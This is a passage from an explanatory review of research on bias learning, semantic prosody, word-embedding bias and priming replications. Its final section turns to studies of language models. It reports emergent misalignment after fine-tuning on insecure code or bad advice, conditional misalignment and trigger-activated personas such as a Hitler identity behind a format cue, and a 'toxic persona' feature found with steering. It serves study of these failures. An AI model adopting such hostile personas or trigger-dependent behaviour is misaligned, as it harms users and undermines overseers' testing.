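The payoff is 1 if the player shares and 0 if not, and the choice is 1 if the demonstrator picks that player. Suppose the old value is 0.5, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1. If the demonstrator picks the player and the player shares nothing, the payoff term lowers the value by 0.10 and the choice term raises it by 0.05, so the new value is 0.45. An observer who learned only from payoffs would end at 0.40. In the real data, payoffs had about twice as much influence as choices. Observers also reported that the favoured group had shared more often, so they mistook the demonstrator's preference for a fact about the players.

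In the first experiment, observers did not notice that their demonstrator favoured one group. The data were about 21 times as likely if observers saw no difference as if they did. But in the fifth experiment, observers of strongly biased demonstrators noticed the favouritism and still took on the preference. So the learning does not depend on failing to notice the favouritism, although Schultner and colleagues emphasise unawareness in their summary.

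In that fifth experiment, even observers who believed that a computer had picked the players at random acquired the preference, although random picks are no evidence of who is generous. Seeing a player chosen more often may be enough to create the preference, perhaps because it draws attention to that player. However, observers followed a demonstrator's bias more closely when the demonstrator seemed competent (a correlation of 0.51) than when the demonstrator seemed incompetent (0.30).

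The six experiments had 1,550 participants in total, which gives them much more statistical power than the television studies. However, one team ran all of them, and observers made their choices right after watching.

### The company words keep

Word choice can also convey an unstated attitude. Semantic prosody is a neutral word's tendency to appear with good or bad things. For example, people rate the verb "cause" as neutral when they see it alone, but the nouns that most often follow it include "death", "problems", "damage" and "pain". The linguist Lelia Glass calls this pattern striking and unexplained.

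David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz tested whether a word's usual positive or negative contexts affect people's judgement. The University of Michigan's *Word choice* reports their five original experiments, which compared "cause" with "produce", a near-synonym that isn't as closely associated with bad things. In one example from *Semantic Prosody* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2023), people read about "endocrination", an invented medical outcome, and were more likely to assume it was bad if it was "caused" rather than "produced". Participants also used more negative words to complete the sentence "The new supervisor caused…" than "The new supervisor produced…". *Semantic Prosody* also describes a positive effect, in which people thought better of a bank whose slogan used "lend" instead of "loan".

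It is less clear that readers absorb an attitude here. English speakers mostly use "cause" for bad outcomes, so a reader who sees the unknown word "endocrination" after it can reasonably infer that endocrination is bad. The bank result is harder to explain this way, because readers already know what a loan is. People who rate "cause" as neutral may also still know that it usually precedes words for bad outcomes. To test whether they do, a study would have to ask them which nouns usually follow it.

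Other linguists have found the pattern in collections of text, but these results on judgement come from Hauser and Schwarz themselves. People must have learned the associations long before the experiment, so they last, but the experiments measure only their immediate effect on a judgement or a sentence. None of the experiments described here tests whether the bank would win more customers.

### Attitudes in word statistics

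Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed in 2017 that a computer can recover attitudes from how words are used together in text. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 1 for words that appear in very similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

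Their Word Embedding Association Test imitates the IAT but replaces reaction times with similarities:

association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

Suppose "rose" has an average similarity of 0.45 to the pleasant words and 0.25 to the unpleasant ones, while "wasp" has 0.20 and 0.35. Subtracting the second number from the first gives an association of 0.20 for "rose" and −0.15 for "wasp". The test compares the average association for a set of flower words with the average for a set of insect words, then reshuffles the words between the two sets many times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large.

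*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) recounts how embeddings trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduced biases that the IAT had found in people. In these embeddings, flowers had more positive associations than insects, and typically white American names had more positive associations than typically black ones. Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019).

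Large text collections include openly prejudiced sentences as well as subtle differences in wording, and the test adds them together, so the result does not show that those biases were hidden in the text. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the score mixes explicit and implicit bias and so measures neither properly. The test also does not show that people acquire their attitudes from word statistics, because people who already hold an attitude will write text that reflects it.

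Chatbots can take a text version of the test. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues asked eight language models, all trained to avoid expressing prejudice, to match each word in a list with one of two groups or names. The answers followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, even though such models can pass tests that ask about prejudice directly. The matches also helped predict which of two people a model would choose in simulated decisions.

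### Copying mannerisms

People may pick up mannerisms from each other as well as attitudes. In *The Chameleon Effect*, Chartrand and Bargh (1999) gave that name to unconscious mimicry of another person's postures, mannerisms and expressions. In their first experiment, participants described photographs with two strangers in turn, both working for the experimenters. One rubbed her face and the other shook her foot. Participants rubbed their faces more with the stranger who rubbed hers, and shook their feet more with the one who shook her foot.

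Later evidence is mixed. A replication database, FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, lists one repeat of the study, from 2022, in which people copied smiling but not face rubbing or foot shaking. Förster, Felser and Röseler call this preregistered experiment a partial success in *Replication of the Chameleon Effect (Chartrand & Bargh, 1999, Study 1)* and acknowledge limitations in how they ran it. Smiling is the least convincing evidence of the three behaviours, since people ordinarily return smiles out of politeness. Participants in the original study changed their mannerisms when they changed partners, so the copying seems to have lasted little longer than each encounter.

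Chartrand and Bargh's explanation was that merely perceiving a behaviour makes a person more likely to do it. The same idea underlies many of the best-known social priming experiments, which have a much longer replication record.

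## Which subliminal and social priming effects have replicated?

Chartrand and Bargh's explanation of mimicry is part of a much larger body of research on priming, in which one stimulus affects how people respond to a later one. Psychologists have used the term for three different claims. The first, masked priming, is that a stimulus affects a key press made a moment later. The second, social priming, is that a stimulus affects judgements and behaviour over the next few minutes. The third and boldest is that a message nobody can see may change what people buy or like for days. Writers often cite evidence for one claim to support another, but the three have very different replication records.

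### Masked words and quick responses

*Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (Greenwald, Draine and Abrams, 1996) describes how to hide a word. A string of consonants such as GKQHMPDGFQBYLG appears on the screen for 100 milliseconds. A word such as "kiss" or "bomb" replaces it for 17, 33 or 50 milliseconds, and another string of consonants then covers the word for 17 milliseconds. Shortly afterwards, a visible word appears, and the participant presses one key if it is pleasant and another if it is unpleasant.

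A 1999 article from the Center for Inquiry compares the mask to the cold water that stops pasta from cooking. According to Greenwald and colleagues, the mask, a second string of consonants, keeps the hidden word from moving from a brief sensory store into working memory, but by then the brain has already begun to process the word's meaning.

Most researchers measure how fast people respond to the visible word. Greenwald and colleagues instead made people respond within a narrow window, at first between 383 and 517 milliseconds after the visible word appeared. Few people can be accurate at that speed, so the experimenters could count mistakes. People made more mistakes when the hidden word clashed with the visible one, as "bomb" does with "happy", than when they matched.

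The hidden word had a strong effect when the visible word started 67 milliseconds after it, but only a weak one when the gap was much longer than 100 milliseconds. When the experimenters removed the masks, so that people could see the first word, it still had a strong effect after 400 milliseconds.

A visible first word had less influence if the previous pair had clashed, as if people had just learned not to rely on it, but a hidden word had the same influence either way. Greenwald and colleagues think earlier researchers had so much trouble finding the effect of hidden words because it is brief and nearly all of those researchers had left more than 250 milliseconds between the two words.

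*Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009) combined 156 experimental conditions from 54 studies, eight of them unpublished. When people sorted visible items into categories, such as numbers above and below five, the average priming effect was d = 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.00). When they read a word aloud or decided whether a string of letters was a word, it was 0.47 (0.36 to 0.59). The categorisation studies showed no sign of publication bias. In the other studies, larger samples tended to give slightly smaller effects.

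These d values are mean differences divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so they are not comparable with the social priming effect sizes below, which come from comparing separate groups of people.

Part of the priming effect may come from learned key presses rather than meaning. In the categorisation studies, each visible item appeared 68 times on average. Someone who has pressed the left key for "1" dozens of times may start to press it whenever a 1 appears, hidden or not. The average effect was 1.08 for hidden items that also appeared as visible ones, but only 0.57 for hidden items that people never had to respond to.

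In *Parts Outweigh the Whole (Word) in Unconscious Analysis of Meaning*, Abrams and Greenwald found that after people had repeatedly classified "angel" and "warm" as pleasant, the subliminal nonsense string "anrm" affected them like a pleasant word. People seem to have responded to fragments of familiar words, much as participants in artificial grammar experiments respond to familiar pairs of letters.

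Habits and fragments probably do not explain everything, because hidden items still had an effect when people had never responded to them before. Hidden words also had an effect in the reading and word-recognition tasks, where related and unrelated words call for the same response. But the processing may be shallow. Saponaro (2026) found that hidden words activated only associations encoded in language, not metaphorical ones, even when those were very familiar. The effect also depends on attention. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) found that hidden numbers did not influence people whose attention was on a different moment in the trial.

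### Could people see the words?

Researchers can reliably make a masked word affect a quick response, but it is less certain that people are unaware of the word when this happens.

Hidden items had more effect in experiments where people could see them better. Among the 58 categorisation conditions that reported d′, the measure of how well people can tell the hidden items apart, Van den Bussche and colleagues fitted this line:

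effect size = 0.44 + 1.04 × d′

If people cannot tell the items apart at all, d′ is zero and the predicted effect is 0.44. Van den Bussche and colleagues took this as evidence that priming can occur without awareness. Greenwald and colleagues made the same argument using the scores of individual participants.

The argument has a weakness related to the regression to the mean that Shanks described. Suppose the true effect equals visibility, so that people who see nothing show no priming, and the effect and visibility both average 0.4. If noise in the visibility test halves the slope of the fitted line, the line still passes through the average but predicts an effect of 0.2 at zero visibility. A noisy visibility test can therefore make priming appear unconscious when it isn't. The problem should be smaller for Van den Bussche and colleagues because they analyzed group averages rather than individuals.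 However, only four of the 68 conditions with reading and word-recognition tasks reported d′.

Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020) argued in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* that a clear difference in average response times may rest on very little information about each hidden item, as in the example of babies' weights. Meyen later applied the same objection to contextual cuing.

Their main example is a 2014 study by ten Brinke and colleagues, who reported that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants who watched videos of suspects and judged who was lying were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another task, a masked photograph of a suspect appeared before words such as "deceitful" or "honest", and people responded faster when the word matched what the suspect had done.

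Franz and von Luxburg later used the response time on each trial to classify the suspects as liars or truth-tellers, and were right 50.6% of the time. The response times contained almost no information about who was lying, and not significantly more than people's own judgements, which were right 49.6% of the time. That second figure had a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a true advantage of one point. But an advantage of that size would hardly support the claim that the unconscious mind is good at catching liars.

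Meyen and colleagues also repeated the behavioural part of a landmark 1998 masked-digit experiment by Dehaene and colleagues and found a similar lack of support for unconscious processing. They then reanalysed 15 influential studies and concluded that many needed reinterpretation.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *Is masked syntactic priming unconscious?* is a meta-analysis of experiments on whether hidden words affect how people process grammar. It found that the visibility tests had low statistical power and that participants could see the supposedly subliminal words at better than chance levels. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* uses new data to show that low power and selecting seemingly unaware participants can each create false evidence of unconscious priming.

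Words that people do not see may still influence them, because a comparison that finds no advantage for response times may have missed a small one. But the usual evidence, a clear priming effect in people who do poorly on a visibility test, cannot establish that the effect was unconscious.

### Old-age words and walking speed

John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published the most famous social priming experiment in 1996. Students unscrambled sets of words to make sentences. For one group, the sets included words associated with old age, such as "grey". As the students left, an assistant with a stopwatch timed their walk down the corridor. Those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly. When asked afterwards, only one of 19 students seemed aware that the words might have had an influence.

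Bargh and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack gives the effect sizes as d = 1.04 and 0.79 in *Elderly Priming* (Replication Index, 2026). Both are very large for psychology, especially for such a slight cue.

In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels and timed them with hidden infrared sensors. The students who had seen old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk down the corridor, and the others took 6.39. The difference was not significant, and its direction was opposite to the one predicted.

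In a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues tested whether the experimenters could have caused the original result. They recruited ten experimenters and told half that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other half that the words would make people walk faster. To make this convincing, they had each experimenter first test an actor who posed as a participant and behaved as predicted. The experimenters then tested 50 real participants, knowing which had seen the old-age words.

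| What experimenters expected | Timing method | After old-age words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared sensors | 6.95 seconds | 6.52 seconds |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 seconds | 6.73 seconds |
| Faster walking | Infrared sensors | 6.07 seconds | 6.01 seconds |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 seconds | 6.43 seconds |

The sensors registered slower walking only when the experimenters expected it. The experimenters' own stopwatch readings showed an effect in whichever direction they expected, so some of that effect came from timing errors. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the experimenters' behaviour had influenced the participants. If so, the participants picked up an unstated expectation from the experimenters' manner. But the experiment was small, with about 25 people for each expectation, and it needs replication as much as the original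 study does.

Bargh replied that his experimenters had not known who had seen which words. If so, their expectations cannot explain his result. He also suggested several reasons why Doyen and colleagues' first experiment, which had more participants and timed them more accurately, found no effect, including that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness and that putting old-age words in all 30 sentences might have made the theme too obvious. Doyen and colleagues had surveyed 80 people to find words that Belgians associate with old age. When asked to choose one of four pictures, students who had seen the old-age words picked the elderly person more often than chance, so some may have noticed the theme.

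A study of 120 people would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Bargh's. Schimmack estimated a smaller effect, d = 0.42, from the 15 tests of old-age priming available by 2012, after correcting for publication bias. The same study would have had only about a 63% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The confidence interval for Schimmack's estimate runs from −0.01 to 0.71, so there may be no effect. If the effect is about 0.42, Bargh's two studies had only about a 4% chance of both giving significant results.

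In 2012 Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in a bestselling book, urged the leading researchers to settle the matter by replicating each other's work. They never did this as a group. Doyen's team ran another replication that addressed Bargh's objections, and it also failed to reproduce the effect.

A larger project tested an older finding about hostility. In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had people unscramble sentences, either 80% or 20% of which described hostile behaviour. Participants then read about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could seem hostile or not. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

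In 2018 Randy McCarthy and colleagues reported 26 replications with 7,373 people. In the main analysis, which used 22 laboratories, the difference in how people rated Donald was 0.08 points (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.16). This is barely statistically significant and less than a thirtieth of the original effect. When people rated a list of ambiguous behaviours, the difference was also 0.08 points, but in the opposite direction.

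### Two verdicts on social priming

Reviews of the whole field have reached opposite conclusions. In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues combined 862 results from 351 studies that exposed people to an incidental cue and then measured their behavior. The average effect was d = 0.37 compared with a neutral cue. It remained significant after several corrections for publication bias, and they concluded that priming is real and robust.

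*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers only close replications. The 70 replications tested 49 findings with 30,372 people, about ten times as many people as in the original studies.

| Studies | Number | Significant in the original direction | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replications that involved an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
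| Replications by independent teams | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

The original effects averaged 0.72. If the true effect were Dai and colleagues' average of 0.37, a replication of typical size, with 126 people, would have had slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting it, so about half of the independent replications should have succeeded. If there were no effect, luck should have produced about one success across 52 attempts, with a roughly 27% chance of no successes.

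Both reviews can be correct about their own data. Dai and colleagues averaged the studies that researchers had chosen to run and report, while Mac Giolla and colleagues averaged attempts to repeat particular results. A meta-analysis cannot fully correct for unreported failed experiments, because any correction depends on assumptions about what is missing.

In Replication Index's *Priming* (August 2026), Schimmack points out that only three of the 224 reports in Dai and colleagues' meta-analysis were preregistered, and that their average effect was about 0.02. Three reports are too few to settle anything alone, but only one of the 27 preregistered replications in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review was significant. Dai and colleagues also note that an earlier meta-analysis of studies that used money as a cue found no significant effect in the preregistered ones.

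Schimmack also objects that an average above zero does not show that any particular experiment works. The results in Dai and colleagues' collection varied widely, but the team did not calculate the range in which a new study's true effect would probably fall. Schimmack says that range includes negative effects. He adds that the collection combined very different primes, including religious words, pictures of money and stereotypes, with outcomes ranging from donations to reaction times.

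His most important objection concerns awareness. In about 84% of the results, people could see the cue, and only 38% of the results came from studies that afterwards asked participants increasingly specific questions about what they had noticed. Someone who sees the word "succeed" may decide to try harder or guess what the experimenter wants, and neither would be surprising. So even if the average of 0.37 were accurate, it would not show that cues change people's behaviour without their realising it.

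Doyen and colleagues' 2014 review set out four requirements for an awareness measure, and even this questioning meets none of them. Some researchers have seen it as a warning sign when more than 5% of participants report the connection, so they have a reason to hope the questions reveal little.

### The hidden-moderator argument

Defenders of social priming argue that a failed replication may reveal a condition the effect depends on (a moderator) instead of showing that the effect does not exist. Words related to old age can slow people down only if those people associate old age with slowness, which could vary by country and generation. Copying the original procedure exactly might even make a replication worse if the words mean something different to the new participants. Researchers do not yet know all the conditions that matter, so they cannot be sure that a replication has met them.

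This explanation is reasonable for a single failure. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that it would have to explain all 52, and that defenders could excuse any failure this way unless they specify the necessary conditions in advance. Mac Giolla and colleagues are also unconvinced that the independent teams lacked the original researchers' skill, because more than 160 people worked on those replications.

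Sampling error alone can explain practically all the variation among the 52 results. If priming depended on conditions that differ between laboratories, some independent teams should have met them by chance, and the true effects would vary. A defender of priming would have to argue that every independent team missed the same necessary condition.

Researchers have also used moderators to explain away earlier failures to replicate. Schimmack describes two experiments that Dijksterhuis and colleagues published in 1998, in which people primed with old age walked only slightly more slowly than others (d = 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant). Dijksterhuis and colleagues suggested that a judgement task between the priming words and the walk had weakened the effect, and their paper focused on a different result. Their explanation may be right, but they did not predict it, and readers could easily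 miss that the basic effect had not replicated.

The best evidence for the defence is that 12 of the 18 replications with an original author succeeded. Those authors may know procedural details missing from the published paper, but they may also have had more freedom in analysing the data or more reason to leave failures unpublished. A fair test would have the original researchers design a preregistered study and an independent team collect and analyse the data.

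Another objection is that independent teams chose which findings to repeat. They may have picked ones they already doubted, so their results on 35 findings do not rule out other social priming effects. Mac Giolla and colleagues also left out experiments in which each person took part in both conditions. They accept that their review does not disprove the whole theory, but argue that its supporters now need to produce at least some successful independent replications.

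### Popcorn, self-help tapes and brand names

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films at a cinema in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. The story alarmed the public and made subliminal advertising famous. Vicary never published a proper account, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little data to be meaningful.

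Later studies of subliminal advertising have found little effect on what people choose. In Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?*, Schimmack cites an older meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.059 with consumer choice. That equals a d of about 0.12, or 53% of people choosing a product after a hidden advert compared with 47% without one. An experiment would need more than 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

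Some researchers have reported larger effects under special conditions. In 2006 Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" at people who were busy with another task. Thirsty participants became more likely to choose that drink, but the others did not. On this account, a hidden brand name cannot create a desire but may influence how people satisfy one they already have. Participants chose straight after the flashes, unlike most people who see advertising. Schimmack considers even these later positive results unreliable.

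Other experimenters have claimed much longer effects. In their 2014 review, Doyen and colleagues describe a study in which hidden images of the Israeli flag appeared to affect how people voted weeks later, and another in which fast-food logos, flashed for 12 milliseconds, seemed to make people more impatient. They object that almost none of these studies properly tested whether people could see the images. The fast-food study, for instance, relied on participants' reports that they saw only blocks of colour. The claims are also hard to reconcile with Greenwald and colleagues' finding that the influence of a hidden word fades after about a tenth of a second and leaves no trace on the next trial.

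Trials of self-help tapes tested lasting change more directly. In the 1980s, companies sold recordings of music or nature sounds that supposedly contained inaudible messages to improve memory or self-esteem. Greenwald and three colleagues published three trials of these tapes in 1991. The volunteers wanted the promised improvement and listened to a tape every day for five weeks. Half unknowingly received a mislabeled tape, so someone who believed she had a memory tape might have been listening to a self-esteem tape.

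Neither kind of tape had its advertised effect. People's scores for both memory and self-esteem rose somewhat whichever tape they used, perhaps because they expected to improve or had taken the tests before. More than a third believed they had improved in whichever of the two the label named, even when the tape contained the messages meant for the other.

### Liking shapes without recognising them

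The mere exposure effect is the most plausible evidence that people can learn something lasting from subliminal stimuli. It is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Unlike subliminal conditioning, it doesn't require people to learn a connection between the stimulus and something pleasant.

In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc showed 24 people ten irregular octagons, five times each, for one millisecond per showing. They then paired each octagon with a new one and asked participants which they liked better and which they had seen before. Participants preferred the old shape 60% of the time but recognized it only 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

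This experiment avoids the fault that Meyen and colleagues found in much masked priming research, because both questions used the same pairs and the same scoring. But it was small. With only 240 judgements of each kind, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true recognition rate could have been as high as 54%. The difference between 60% and 48% is still larger than chance would usually produce.

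Other teams found the effect too, and John Seamon and colleagues reported in 1983 that the preference was still present a week later. But people may not actually like the old shapes more. In 1987 George Mandler and colleagues found that people also tended to pick the old shapes when asked which looked brighter, and when asked which looked darker. Earlier exposure may just make a shape easier to process, and people may take the vague feeling of ease as a reason to choose it for many different questions.

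In 2007 Ben Newell and David Shanks found little evidence that people preferred shapes or faces they could not recognise. No replication project comparable to those on social priming has settled whether they do.

The table lists these records. The effect sizes are on different scales, so only rows that report the same measure for the same kind of comparison can be ranked against each other.

| Claim | Size | How long it lasts | Replication status |
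|---|---|---|---|
| A masked word affects a quick response | d = 0.80 for categorising and 0.47 for reading or recognising words, measured within people | About a tenth of a second for a word's meaning | Many laboratories have found it, but it is disputed whether people are unaware of the word |
| An incidental cue, usually visible, changes behaviour | d = 0.72 in the original studies, 0.37 in a broad meta-analysis and 0.002 in independent close replications | Researchers usually measure it within minutes | None of 52 independent close replications succeeded |
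| Hostile sentences make a stranger seem hostile | About 3 points out of 10 originally, 0.08 in the replications | Measured within minutes | Almost no effect in 22 laboratories |
| A hidden advert changes what people choose | Correlation of about 0.06 | Mostly tested straight afterwards | Larger effects only under narrow conditions, and not reliably |
| Hidden messages on tapes improve memory or self-esteem | No effect beyond what people expected | Tested after five weeks of use | Failed in all three trials |
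| People prefer shapes they were shown but cannot recognise | 60% chose the old shape, compared with 50% by chance | Up to a week in one report | Some successes and some failures, with no large preregistered test |

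## What traits do language models infer from data that never states them?

Some of what a fine-tuned language model learns is never stated in its training data, although a careful reader who saw all the examples together could work it out. The model keeps what it learns because training has changed its weights, whereas most of the priming effects that psychologists have reported fade within minutes, if they exist at all.

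### Piecing together a city or a person

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on distances to five cities with made-up names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. A typical example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No example named the real city or its country. When the researchers later asked which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, the models often answered correctly.

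One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, and distances to a few more cities narrow it down to a single spot. The researchers made this harder by adding noise and leaving out every known city within 2,000 kilometres. A model that answers "France" about every place will be right about one of the five, so they also checked how often the models gave the same answer when asked about the other places. The models gave the correct answer for a place more often than they gave that answer for the others.

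Other models learned from individual coin flips that a coin was biased, or from pairs such as f(19) = 6 that a function divides by three and rounds down. But the results were unreliable. The models failed to learn some functions, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the larger GPT-4.

When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. This suggests that the models worked out the city during training rather than simply recalling the examples when asked. The comparison was somewhat unfair to prompting, because the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from training and did not let the models reason in writing.

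Scattered examples can also together identify a person. In December 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a dataset with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Many people would give that answer, but hardly anyone else would give all 90. These questions all asked for an unusual answer format, and the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples without it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 models trained on this data behaved normally unless a question asked for the unusual format. When one did, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile.

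A reader's comment on *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes another result from the December paper. A model acted like Donald Trump, the 45th US president, when given the trigger "45", which apparently was not in its training data.

### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

A model can infer a disposition in much the same way. Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

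*Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Science Media Centre España says the rate of misaligned answers reached about 50% in newer models. The misaligned-answer rates come from a small set of open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, so they do not show how often the model would give such answers in ordinary use.

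Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. All the incorrect sets caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did, while the correct sets caused none. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones.

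GPT-4o wrote the incorrect answers because it was told to, so the fine-tuned version might have picked up a general malice from their wording. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns only from a score for each one. Rewarding wrong answers still made models broadly misaligned, so this can happen without giving a model wrong answers to imitate.

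The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They measured susceptibility as the share of the possible increase that actually occurred:

susceptibility = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

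If a model behaves badly in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, its susceptibility is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen's near-zero score may be due to the training method, because its LoRA adapters changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers.

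Training on the original insecure code had surprisingly little effect on these models. The rate of misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions, averaged over all eight models, was 0.00. But discrimination rose by 0.18 on the susceptibility scale, so models can change in ways those questions don't detect. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and only briefly, so longer training might have produced more misalignment.

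Incidental details of the data, such as answer length, matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect came largely from a difference in answer length between the good and bad examples. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported that 35 training steps on secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%. It would be worth checking whether answer length contributed to that result.

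### The same code with an innocent purpose

In one of two controls, Betley and colleagues trained the model on secure answers to the same programming requests. It did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the cause.

The second control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure programming. The model learned to produce the same code but did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lies in what the answer implies about the assistant. An assistant seems malicious if it slips a security hole into a stranger's program, but merely helpful if a teacher asked for the flawed code as an example.

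An experiment that used prompts instead of training supports the idea that context matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice into a prompt. Of the model's scored answers to other questions, 32% to 34% were misaligned when the advice appeared as demonstrations of how the assistant answers, compared with only about 1% when the same text appeared as documents.

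Some misalignment remained despite the innocent purpose. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the version with legitimate requests and found almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they added a sentence about preparing class materials and a note that the request was legitimate, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

They call this conditional misalignment, and they also found it when they tried to make the data safer in other ways, including diluting bad examples with good ones and training on good examples afterwards.

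| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Ordinary chat with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
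| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% |

In the recipes used to train the model, only the fish dishes contained poison. The model answered safely when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have considered it safe.

### A character the model already represents

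According to Nature Asia (2026), it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks. In the leading account, a base model learns from text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, some of them malicious, and has to represent all of them to predict what they will write next. Fine-tuning on insecure code rewards any change that makes insecure code more probable, including strengthening a malicious character the model already represents. That character also has opinions about humanity and ideas for making money, so the model's other answers change too.

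Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They then used each as a steering vector to see which could make the original model misaligned.

The most powerful feature was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model had given any misaligned answers in testing.

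The steering results are good evidence that the feature can cause misalignment. They are weaker evidence that the misalignment comes from a single villainous persona, because nine other features had similar effects, and several of those related to sarcasm. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful advice.

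Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simpler way to find a trait inside a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers record the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not, then subtract the averages:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

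steered activation = activation + α × persona vector

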